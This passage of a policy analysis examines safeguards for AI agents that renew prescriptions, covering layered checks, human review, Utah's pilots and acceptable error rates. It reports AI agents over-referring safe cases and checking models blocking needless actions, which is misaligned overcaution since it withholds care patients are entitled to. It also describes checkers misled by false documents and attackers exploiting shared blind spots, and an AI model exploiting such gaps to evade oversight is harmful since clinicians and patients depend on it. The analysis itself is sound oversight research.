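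Several layers can fail together when they depend on the same input, as happened with the misleading documents. The agents opened the altered document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they made a serious error. In those runs, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited it as their source. The agents had read the false information and relied on it. The rules could confirm that a cited document existed and was current, but not that it was accurate, and the checking model read the same documents as the agent. With both layers in place, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a serious error.

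Replacing the small checker with a much stronger model for two of the agents did not reduce serious errors any further. The stronger model blocked about half as many actions, and a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary. The test was small, but it fits the view that the remaining errors came from convincing false evidence, which may also mislead a stronger model.

About two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary. In one run of the collapsed lung scenario, the safeguards wrongly blocked an agent's summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without a serious error, but it never saved the summary. Across the study, unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks agents completed correctly, because an agent could revise a blocked action and try again. In longer, non-clinical tasks, however, *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that agents often failed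 to recover after a block. In a clinic, each unnecessary block would also take up time if a person had to resolve it.

Eminovic and colleagues warn that their error rates are not estimates for routine practice, because all the cases were synthetic, in German and limited to text in one simulated environment. The small gain from each layer is still a reason to doubt any combined miss rate that a manufacturer calculates by multiplying the rates of its layers without testing them together.

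### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could ask the manufacturer to repeat the on-and-off test, described earlier for the checking model, on each safeguard in turn. But if the renewal agent's rule check and checking model both catch every overdue kidney test, switching off either one changes nothing, and a reader might wrongly conclude that neither is needed. The manufacturer should therefore also switch layers off in combination. Three layers have only eight on-and-off combinations, so this is feasible when the layers are automated.

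A second request could be for a measurement of how often the layers miss the same cases. This requires every layer to judge every dangerous test case, including those an earlier layer has already stopped. Suppose the company plants 1,000 dangerous renewals, and the rule check and checking model each miss 100. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the same renewals. If they both miss the same 50, the checking model catches only half of what gets past the rules, and the company should use that figure instead of the 90% the model catches across all 1,000. The layers are designed to make shared misses rare, so the test needs many dangerous cases to give a reliable estimate.

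The results should also be reported separately for each kind of danger. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss a check that is valuable only in a small, identifiable group of cases. For example, a rule about kidney function might rarely change the outcome overall but be the only layer that reliably protects patients with failing kidneys.

Manufacturers need a consistent way to count cases that a layer refers to a person. In Yang's study, one language model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. That choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral protects the patient only if the clinician makes the right decision, so it is fairest to report both figures until someone has tested how well clinicians decide these cases. Manufacturers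 should also report how many safe renewals each layer stopped, because a layer that referred everything would have a miss rate of zero if referrals counted as caught.

Where the overlap is large, a regulator could ask for a different kind of check. Switching the checking model to another vendor is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. NOHARM found a modest benefit from mixing companies, while Yang found no clear advantage among the pairs whose model versions were properly recorded. The renewal agent would probably gain more from a source that the other layers do not use. For example, it could compare the clinic's record with pharmacy data to find a dose that another doctor had changed. The fixed questions suggested earlier, about bleeding and new medicines, would also bring in information that a patient might not volunteer.

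These measurements apply only to the versions the company tested. The company should therefore record which model answered each request and repeat the overlap tests when a supplier changes a model that more than one layer uses.

Overlap measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how the layers will perform against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can reuse any case that every layer misses. Layers that together miss 1% of cases among ordinary patients could miss close to 100% of that attacker's attempts, so a manufacturer would also need to have skilled people attack the complete system in separate tests.

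## Human review as a safeguard

The calculation for three stacked layers assumed that a clinician misses one dangerous renewal in ten. In experiments, clinicians often do much worse after software suggests a wrong answer. "Human review" can also mean anything from approving every prescription to reading a few of them a month later, and these protect patients to very different degrees.

### Four kinds of review

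| Kind | What the clinician does | Whom it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Approves or rejects each renewal before it goes out | This patient, if the clinician notices the problem |
| Review afterwards | Reads every decision after the agent has acted | Later patients, and this one if the review comes soon enough |
| Sampling | Reads a fraction of past decisions | Mostly later patients |
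| Power to intervene | Takes over cases the agent refers, or stops the agent | Anyone whose case the agent or its monitoring flags |

A clinician who reads each day's renewals that evening could phone the woman on apixaban who mentions black stools after she has taken a dose or two. If the company instead reads 10% of renewals once a month, there is a 90% chance that nobody reads hers, and anyone who does may be weeks late.

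Sampling also often misses rare errors. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance. Sampling is more useful for common faults, such as an agent that often forgets to ask about allergies.

Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer knows when to intervene. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) contrast the "human in the loop", who checks an output and takes the final action, with the "human on the loop", who takes over only difficult cases. They compare the second to a school principal who learns of trouble when a student turns up at the office. Human-on-the-loop review relies on the AI to recognise its own limits, which they consider one of its weaker skills. If an agent overlooked the black stools,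 nothing would prompt it to refer the case.

Clinicians can also approve a protocol in advance, as they do with the insulin app UpDoc. Their judgement then goes into the rules, and nobody has to review individual cases as they arise.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

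- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. The same article generally requires two people to verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine, so an agent that renews prescriptions on its own could comply if trained staff could follow its work and stop it. A training slide would arguably satisfy the requirement to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what a tired reviewer does.

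European data protection law also generally allows people to refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a company that relied on it would still have to offer human intervention to a patient who contested a refused renewal.

American device law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The FDA considers clinician supervision mainly when it decides which functions to regulate and how risky they are. The exclusion for decision support depends on whether clinicians can check the software's advice, not on how often they catch its mistakes.

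### How often reviewers catch errors

The most direct evidence on language models comes from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources. Average scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points.

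The trial was small and had no group working without AI. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much good advice helped, and the trial could not measure how far bad advice pushed doctors below their unaided performance.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model also highlighted parts of the X-ray to explain its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. This casts doubt on the FDA's reliance on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation, though a written reason may be easier to judge than a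 highlighted area on an X-ray.

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, every group graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced got 46% right.

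These experiments contained many wrong answers, but a working agent should produce few, which could make reviewers worse at catching them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a medication summary is a different task, but a clinician who has approved 400 sound renewals in a row has similar reasons to stop looking closely. If so, improving the agent could make human review a weaker safeguard.

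Review works better when the draft is good and the interface suits the job. Google tested this with a restricted version of AMIE, its research system for medical conversations (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The system interviewed actors playing patients but could not give them individual medical advice. It then wrote up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician edited or approved before the patient saw it. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care physicians did the same intake under the same restriction.

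The AI's interviews and summaries scored higher than those of either human group, and so did the final decisions after physician review. Overseeing the AI also took less time than physicians had needed for full consultations in earlier work. The paper acknowledges that the setup probably underestimates clinicians, who do not normally work under such a restriction. The trial measured the quality of the joint decision and did not test how many planted errors the overseers would find. Its results are therefore compatible with those on automation bias, because a physician who relies on a good draft will usually do well.

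### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to review clinicians' decisions. The tool, AI Consult, is built on an OpenAI model and runs in the background of the patient record. It shows green if it finds nothing to flag, yellow for advice the clinician may want to consider, and red for a problem the clinician has to look at. The clinician makes the final decision.

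Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups. Korom and colleagues attribute the result partly to Penda's active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, so installing it alone may achieve less.

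The order in which the clinician and the AI work probably matters. Penda's clinicians usually form a view before the AI comments, so a mistaken comment is a false alarm that they can dismiss. When a clinician instead reviews an agent's proposal, a mistake stands unless someone objects. The clinic with the hypothetical renewal agent could copy Penda's order by having the clinician decide from the conversation and the record before seeing the agent's answer. Doing this for every renewal would save little time, but doing it for a random tenth would show how often clinicians and the agent independently agree.

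### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Utah's pilots are the fullest example of a state planning in advance to remove human approval. The terms differ between companies.

| Pilot | Approval before sending | Full review afterwards | Later sampling | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals for chronic conditions | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | State approval; no pass mark in the signed agreement |
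| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement with physicians, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's first threshold has changed since the parties signed the agreement. It was originally 250 patients in total, which could have let the agent start acting alone on a drug that reviewers had hardly seen. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, and only with the office's approval. Counting within each group ensures that 250 blood pressure renewals cannot qualify the agent to renew blood thinners, although 250 cases may reveal little about rare harms. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot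 Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes the agent moving directly from approval to review of a random sample of about 10%, but the signed agreement requires complete retrospective review for 1,000 patients in between.

Accounts of Nolla's stages also differ. The review schedule in the table comes from ASCO AI in Oncology, while the test for moving to the next stage comes from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter start for such pilots, with two independent physicians approving every prescription. Its later checks are slower, with weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third. A severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing and restores physician review of every prescription.

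By December 2026, neither company was publicly known to have left its first stage. In July, the Associated Press reported that physicians still reviewed every Doctronic renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October, and the state's FAQ does not mention an extension or any medication group moving to the next stage. Nolla's pilot began only in the autumn. Nolla's figure of more than 96% clinician agreement with its treatment recommendations comes from cases before the pilot.

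The only substantial results come from Doctronic's first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew. At least one of two physicians agreed with 97%, according to the state's review as quoted in *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Reviewers considered 69% of the agent's referrals to physicians appropriate and 31% overcautious.

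If two physicians assessed every recommendation and the 91% counts their individual verdicts, both rejected the renewal in 3% of cases and only one did in about 12%. The physicians would then have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases, slightly less often than they agreed with the agent. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, similarly reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

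The 3% deserves more attention than the average. If the physicians' objections had been unrelated, both would have rejected fewer than 1% of the recommendations, so they were probably reacting to real features of certain cases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that Doctronic had rated the risk in the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside rating would be more persuasive, since the company has an interest in the answer. As one visible effect of review, the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list of drugs Doctronic's agent may handle.

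A high rate of agreement between an agent and its reviewers can come from a good agent, from automation bias or from both. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's agent to reach 98% agreement, and Doctronic's 91% would fall far short of that. Legion's cases may be easier, because its agent cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines and must refer anyone with signs of suicidality or mania. But if physicians agree with each other in only about 88% of cases, the easiest way for a company to reach 98% is to use reviewers who defer to the software. The figure would be much more informative if reviewers decided before seeing the agent's answer.

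The doctor's name stays on the prescription even when doctors no longer review it. Utah requires a licensed physician as prescriber of record so that someone is accountable, but in the later phases that physician may never have seen the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the licensing division would not discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the software, though patients can still sue. A pharmacist who sees a doctor's name could assume that the doctor had looked at the renewal, even though the agreement requires Doctronic to mark it as AI-generated.

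### Should the law require human approval?

Approval before action is the only form of review that can stop a bad renewal from reaching the patient. It also brings in a person who may recognize that black stools in a patient on a blood thinner are an emergency, even if the agent and its checking model both missed this. Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes episodic under the staged design. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made the related point that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

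When the Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April, it cited a physician's review of every refill. That was a reasonable answer at the time, but the state plans to withdraw this protection for each medication group that enters phase two, and it will then need evidence about the agent alone.

One argument against compulsory approval is that it can become a reflexive click. Hospital prescribing systems have long shown doctors warnings about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were unhelpful, so overriding them was often correct, but people who click past hundreds of screens a week will probably click past a few that matter. Approval of that kind hides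 risk, because it could move an agent down the FDA's chart, or even from Class C to Class A under the software standard, while catching few errors.

Approval also costs money. According to Dinsmore, Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends two minutes on each case, the review uses up the whole fee. A company would then have to charge more, subsidise the service or hurry the reviewer. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic pointed out that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. A patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug.

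The access argument is strong against requiring a full appointment, which costs $39 as a video visit with Doctronic's own doctors, but weaker against a two-minute check, since one clinician could do about 200 in a seven-hour day. If ordinary renewals already get little thought, that may justify holding the agent to a modest standard for amlodipine, but it would not excuse a predictable failure to notice bleeding.

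The objection that approval becomes a formality is more serious, because more staff would not fix it, but it is a reason to test the reviewers before deciding whether to keep them. Airport security tests screeners with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags, so supervisors can see who notices them. A clinic could add invented renewals to the approval queue, including some with a buried remark about bleeding, and block them from going any further. This would also make dangerous cases less rare in the queue, which may help reviewers stay alert. If clinicians caught most of the dangerous invented cases, the company could fairly claim the approval step as a safeguard, but if they caught only a third, it should redesign the approval screen or stop making that claim.

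On this evidence, requiring approval for every drug would take up reviewers' limited attention with cases where a mistake does little harm. Compulsory approval is easier to defend for drugs such as apixaban, where one wrong renewal can kill, and for any agent's first months of use. Reviewers could then read fewer cases more carefully, with the patient's own words in front of them. A company might prefer to have a second AI system do the reviewing, but both systems could make the same errors.

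Long reliance on AI may also erode the skill that review depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. A physician who only approves an agent's renewals for several years might also become worse at judging them without the agent, and the clinic would rely on that physician if it switched the agent off.

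## What rate of remaining failure is acceptable

Some dangerous renewals will get past any combination of rules, checking models and clinicians. The residual risk from each hazard can be acceptable while the agent's overall risk is still too high, because a dozen small risks may together outweigh the benefit of a quicker renewal.

### Three legal tests and no general number

The EU device regulation requires that risks be reduced as far as possible and that the benefit to the patient justify any risk that remains, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The test can therefore become stricter as the state of the art improves. If most renewal agents on the market could reliably detect bleeding, one that could not would be harder to defend, even if its own performance had not changed.

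The American test is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device meets the safety part of this test if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when it is used as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count as valid evidence. On the 510(k) route, the older device used for comparison largely sets the standard.

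ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer set the limit on acceptable risk. The limit can be a number, such as one serious bleed per 100,000 renewals, but two companies could choose different numbers for the same agent.

A single acceptable failure rate for all devices would not make sense, because the same rate can be excellent or terrible depending on the benefit. A 1% risk of serious harm might be worth taking for a last-resort heart implant, but not for a thermometer. It also matters whether the rate is measured per renewal or per patient. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one renewal in 10,000, a patient who renews four times a year for ten years has about a 1 in 250 chance of experiencing one.

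### Thresholds for autonomous eye screening

Regulators have accepted or set failure rates for narrower devices. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient, without a doctor having to read the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

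To meet the trial's two main thresholds, the software had to detect at least 85.0% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of other patients (specificity). The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes these figures to "prespecified regulatory requirements" and to the number of patients the company expected to enrol, so they depended partly on what a trial of that size could show.

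The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and missed 25, or about one in eight. It also referred 65 of the 621 patients who did not have it. After correction for deliberately recruiting higher-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded their thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the 85% threshold.

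The software missed mostly less advanced cases and flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. Another 33 patients got no result because their images were too poor, and ten of them had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%, while counting them as caught would raise it to 88%. The higher figure is fair only if clinics follow the label and retest or refer everyone who gets no result.

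These thresholds did not become a rule for later products. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists different thresholds, sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%, for a device of the same legal type that the FDA cleared in 2022. The federal regulation for this type of device requires manufacturers to measure both and report confidence intervals, but it sets no minimum.

### Limits on dangerous errors in glucose sensors

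For some glucose sensors, the FDA did write failure rates into a regulation. An integrated continuous glucose monitor can send its readings directly to an automated insulin system, so a wrong reading can become a wrong dose before anyone notices. The agency set the conditions in 2018, when it classified Dexcom's G6 sensor, and codified them four years later as 21 CFR 862.1355. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study that compares the sensor with laboratory blood tests. In adults, the sensor has to meet these limits, among others:

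| Sensor reading | Close to the blood test | Not grossly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Each percentage applies to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so a sensor with a good average can fail if the study is too small. This standard is stricter than the one in the retinopathy trial, which compared its estimates with the thresholds.

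The regulation has separate limits for the errors most likely to cause a harmful dose. When the sensor reads above 180, no matching blood test in the study may be below 70, because an insulin system could then give more insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low. Likewise, when the sensor reads below 70, no matching blood test may be above 180. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising when it is actually falling fast, or falling when it is actually rising fast.

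Meeting the limit of zero in the study does not guarantee that the error will never happen in use. Even after 3,000 independent readings with no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

### What carries over to agents

The glucose regulation is a good model for a clinical agent because it allows many small errors, few large ones and none of the worst kind in testing. A specification for the hypothetical renewal agent could similarly allow it to disagree with a panel of clinicians on 5% of routine renewals and to miss no more than 1% of overdue kidney tests. It could also require that the agent never renew apixaban in a test conversation where the patient reports bleeding. These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to justify its own.

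The retinopathy thresholds are less transferable because they reflect what happens after an error. If the software wrongly refers a patient, an eye specialist can rule out the disease before anyone treats it. If it wrongly clears a patient, that patient should be tested again later, and the disease usually progresses slowly. The renewal agent has less room for either kind of error, because wrongly refusing a renewal can leave a patient without a blood thinner, and wrongly approving one can cause a bleed within days.

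Both precedents were also tested against a reliable reference. A laboratory can measure glucose, and a specialist reading centre graded the retinal photographs on an established scale. An agent that discusses any symptom with any patient has no such reference. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A narrow agent avoids much of this problem. The renewal agent handles three drugs and makes one of two decisions, so clinicians can list the dangerous situations in advance and say what the agent should do in each.

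### Which comparison to use

Without a laboratory test to compare against, regulators can compare an agent with people. The FDA's discussion paper mentions comparing it with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency also considers measuring the clinician and device as a team, depending on the intended use. Wilson Sonsini describes a further option, which is to compare the device with the care the patient would probably get without it, including delayed care or none.

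How acceptable the retinopathy software's failure rate looks depends on the comparison. The software missed one in eight of the cases that the expert reading centre identified. Ophthalmologists did worse against the same grading scale in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, finding 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on average. Usual care was worse still, because fewer than half of patients with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended.

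For prescription renewals, the median clinician's performance is a realistic standard, but someone would first have to measure how often median clinicians renew drugs they should have stopped. Half of clinicians are better than the median, so their patients could get worse care if they switched to an agent that only matches it. The standard would also depend on whether the comparison used generalists or specialists.

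An expert panel can take its time, look up guidelines and discuss disagreements, so it should catch errors that most individual clinicians would make. Requiring an agent to match the panel on every case would hold it to a standard that few practising doctors meet. The panel is more useful for establishing the right answers and marking the agent against them. Clinicians can take the same test to show what score is realistic.

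A clinician working with AI is the most demanding comparison if the two do better together than either does alone. If a clinic could afford to keep a clinician who catches half of the agent's dangerous errors, showing that the agent beats an unaided doctor would not be enough. But the comparison has to use clinicians as they actually work. Reviewers who approve nearly everything would add little, and the agent would appear to match the team.

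Usual care is the fairest comparison for a patient who has no doctor to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used a version of this comparison in May 2026 when it considered whether to require Doctronic's agent to consult patients' existing health records. It weighed the advantages of those records against the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. But usual care varies, and a company would probably sell the same agent to patients whose usual care is very different. The agent could be a large improvement for someone about to run out of tablets but worse than usual care for someone whose pharmacist and doctor check every renewal.

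A company should not be able to pick the comparison after seeing the results. For the renewal agent, the most sensible combination would be to have a panel define the right answers, then require the agent to do at least as well as the clinicians who now handle those renewals.

### Doctronic's 99% agreement with physicians

Doctronic promotes its Utah renewal service with a figure from a different task. The company's web page *Prescription refills* cites a study of 500 patient encounters in which clinicians agreed with Doctronic's treatment plans 99.2% of the time. *AI-Aided Prescription Renewal Pilot Project Covers Safety Bases* (2026), an article from the advocacy group Independent Women, applies the figure directly to the renewal assistant. Deseret News reported that Doctronic had shared the data with Utah regulators, and according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed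 Utah's Department of Commerce.

The study is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), who all own equity in Doctronic. It covered 500 consecutive urgent care video visits in March 2025, for problems such as sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, but not prescription renewals. The software questioned each patient and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received that note, saw the patient and wrote a second note. GPT-4, a language model, then compared the two plans and rated them compatible in 496 cases.

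This procedure favours agreement, because clinicians who have read a plan may be drawn towards it. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow patients up to see who was right. Agreement on the most likely diagnosis was lower, at 81%.

The other 0.8% was four visits. Hayat and colleagues report that none of the four disagreements carried an immediate or high risk of harm, and give the example of software that recommended much broader tests than the clinician did. Their appendix includes two visits with plans marked as incompatible:

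- A 34-year-old man with long-standing acid reflux had trouble swallowing. Both plans included an endoscopy, but the software added a CT scan, blood tests and other procedures.
- A 42-year-old woman had pain in her side a week after treatment for a urinary infection. The software wanted urine tests and scans, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for symptoms. The physician who reviewed the case preferred the software's note.

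These examples suggest that the four disagreements were not necessarily errors by the software. The 496 agreements also need checking. In one of them, a woman had a sore throat, and the software recommended amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 classified the two plans as compatible. That may be reasonable in urgent care, but for a renewal agent, "renew now" and "renew only after a test" are different decisions.

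Agreement with clinicians is an unreliable measure of how good an AI's advice is. Hayat and colleagues cite an earlier study of another company's system, in which the AI and clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of 461 virtual visits. Expert reviewers nevertheless rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the clinicians'.

The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about renewals. The 91% agreement in the first five months of Utah's pilot is more relevant because it concerns the task the agent performs.

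### How many error-free cases are enough

A run of cases without an error never proves the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
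| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if the first 250 renewals in one of Doctronic's medication groups were all correct, the agent could still be wrong about once in every 84 renewals. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 renewals without an error. With one error, it would need about 47,000.

Ordinary renewals are also an inefficient way to test for rare dangers. Suppose 1% of patients who request apixaban have signs of bleeding. A sample of 250 would include two or three such patients on average, with an 8% chance of including none. The agent could then have a perfect record without having been tested on a patient with signs of bleeding, the most important case.

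Planted cases can reduce the number needed. If the company tests 300 conversations with a bleeding patient and the agent renews in none of them, its miss rate in such cases is probably below 1%. If 1% of real patients are bleeding, fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals would then go wrong in this way. The retinopathy trial used a similar approach with real patients. It deliberately recruited people at higher risk, and about half of the 198 participants with disease came from that group.

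This shortcut works only if the planted conversations are as difficult as real ones and the 1% estimate is right. It also does not cover other dangers, such as failing kidneys or a dose that another doctor has changed, so each of those needs its own test cases.

The table assumes that cases are independent, but errors in the same clinic may share a cause, such as an outdated medication list. Suppose the company collects 30,000 error-free renewals, 1,000 from each of 30 clinics, and the correlation between outcomes within a clinic is only 0.01. The sample is equivalent to roughly 2,700 independent renewals by the same formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two effective votes, so the highest plausible error rate is about 1 in 900. For a similar reason, the FDA's rules for retinal software bar manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

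The FDA has not settled how large studies of generative devices should be. It asked for comments on sample sizes and acknowledged, in aText quoted by Innolitics, that some designs "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints". Lenz expects sample size to be the main difficulty with the kinds of clinical study the discussion paper suggests.

### Expected harm in a million renewals

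Suppose the renewal agent handles a million requests and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong before any checks. At the combined miss rate of 1.07% calculated earlier for layers that share some of their failures, about 107 wrong renewals would reach patients. If the layers failed independently, 10 would. If the safeguards did no better than those in the Charité radiology simulation, where about two-thirds of serious errors remained, nearly 7,000 would. A company that assumed independence without testing it could therefore underestimate the number of errors reaching patients by a factor of several hundred.

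How much harm a given number of errors causes depends on which drugs they involve. Suppose a wrong apixaban renewal causes a serious bleed one time in 20, and a wrong amlodipine renewal causes serious harm one time in 2,000. About five patients would have a serious bleed if all 107 uncaught errors involved apixaban, but probably nobody would be seriously harmed if they all involved amlodipine.

The calculation should also include wrongful refusals. At the combined false-alarm rate of 5.9% calculated earlier, three layers would stop about 58,000 safe renewals in a million requests. If one in 1,000 of those patients ran out of medicine and came to serious harm, 58 people would be harmed, far more than the five with serious bleeds. Tightening the checks to reduce uncaught errors from 107 to 10 could therefore make patients worse off overall, unless someone quickly handled the extra refusals.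 These harm rates are invented, but a manufacturer would need real ones to show that its chosen limit was sensible.

### Whether beating clinicians is enough

The case for accepting an agent that beats clinicians is that it exposes fewer patients to dangerous errors. If clinicians would make 150 such errors in a million renewals and the agent makes 107, using the agent spares 43 patients. Requiring no more than 10 errors per million before release would leave patients with the higher error rate while the company improved its product. The FDA did not demand near-perfection from the retinopathy software, which still found more disease than the ophthalmologists in earlier studies had.

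The million patients need renewals whoever provides them, so scale by itself is not a good objection. But scale makes improvements easier. Getting thousands of clinicians to ask every apixaban patient about black stools would be slow and unreliable, whereas a company only has to add the question to its agent once. European law would generally require a feasible improvement like this even if the agent already made fewer errors than doctors. It is less clear that the American test, which weighs benefits against risks, would require it.

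Clustered errors are a stronger objection. Clinicians make different mistakes, while an agent can repeat the same one with every patient who describes a symptom in a certain way. An agent with 107 errors in a million might make most of them among patients who write in Spanish, leaving that group worse off than with a doctor even if the agent is better on average. An update can also introduce a fault that affects thousands of people before anyone notices. But a company that finds a repeated error can correct it everywhere at once, which is not possible with clinicians. Regulators should therefore look at the agent's performance in each important group of patients as well as its average.

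An average can also hide a change in the kind of harm. An agent might make fewer errors than clinicians because it never misreads a dose, yet miss more bleeding patients. It would look safer by error count but could be more dangerous. Separate limits for the worst errors, as in the glucose regulation, would prevent this misjudgment.

For amlodipine, doing at least as well as usual care in each group of patients is probably a good enough standard. Apixaban justifies also requiring a strict limit on renewals for patients who report bleeding and evidence that the company has made every feasible improvement. The stricter standard would delay some benefits, but a clinician could continue to approve apixaban renewals in the meantime.

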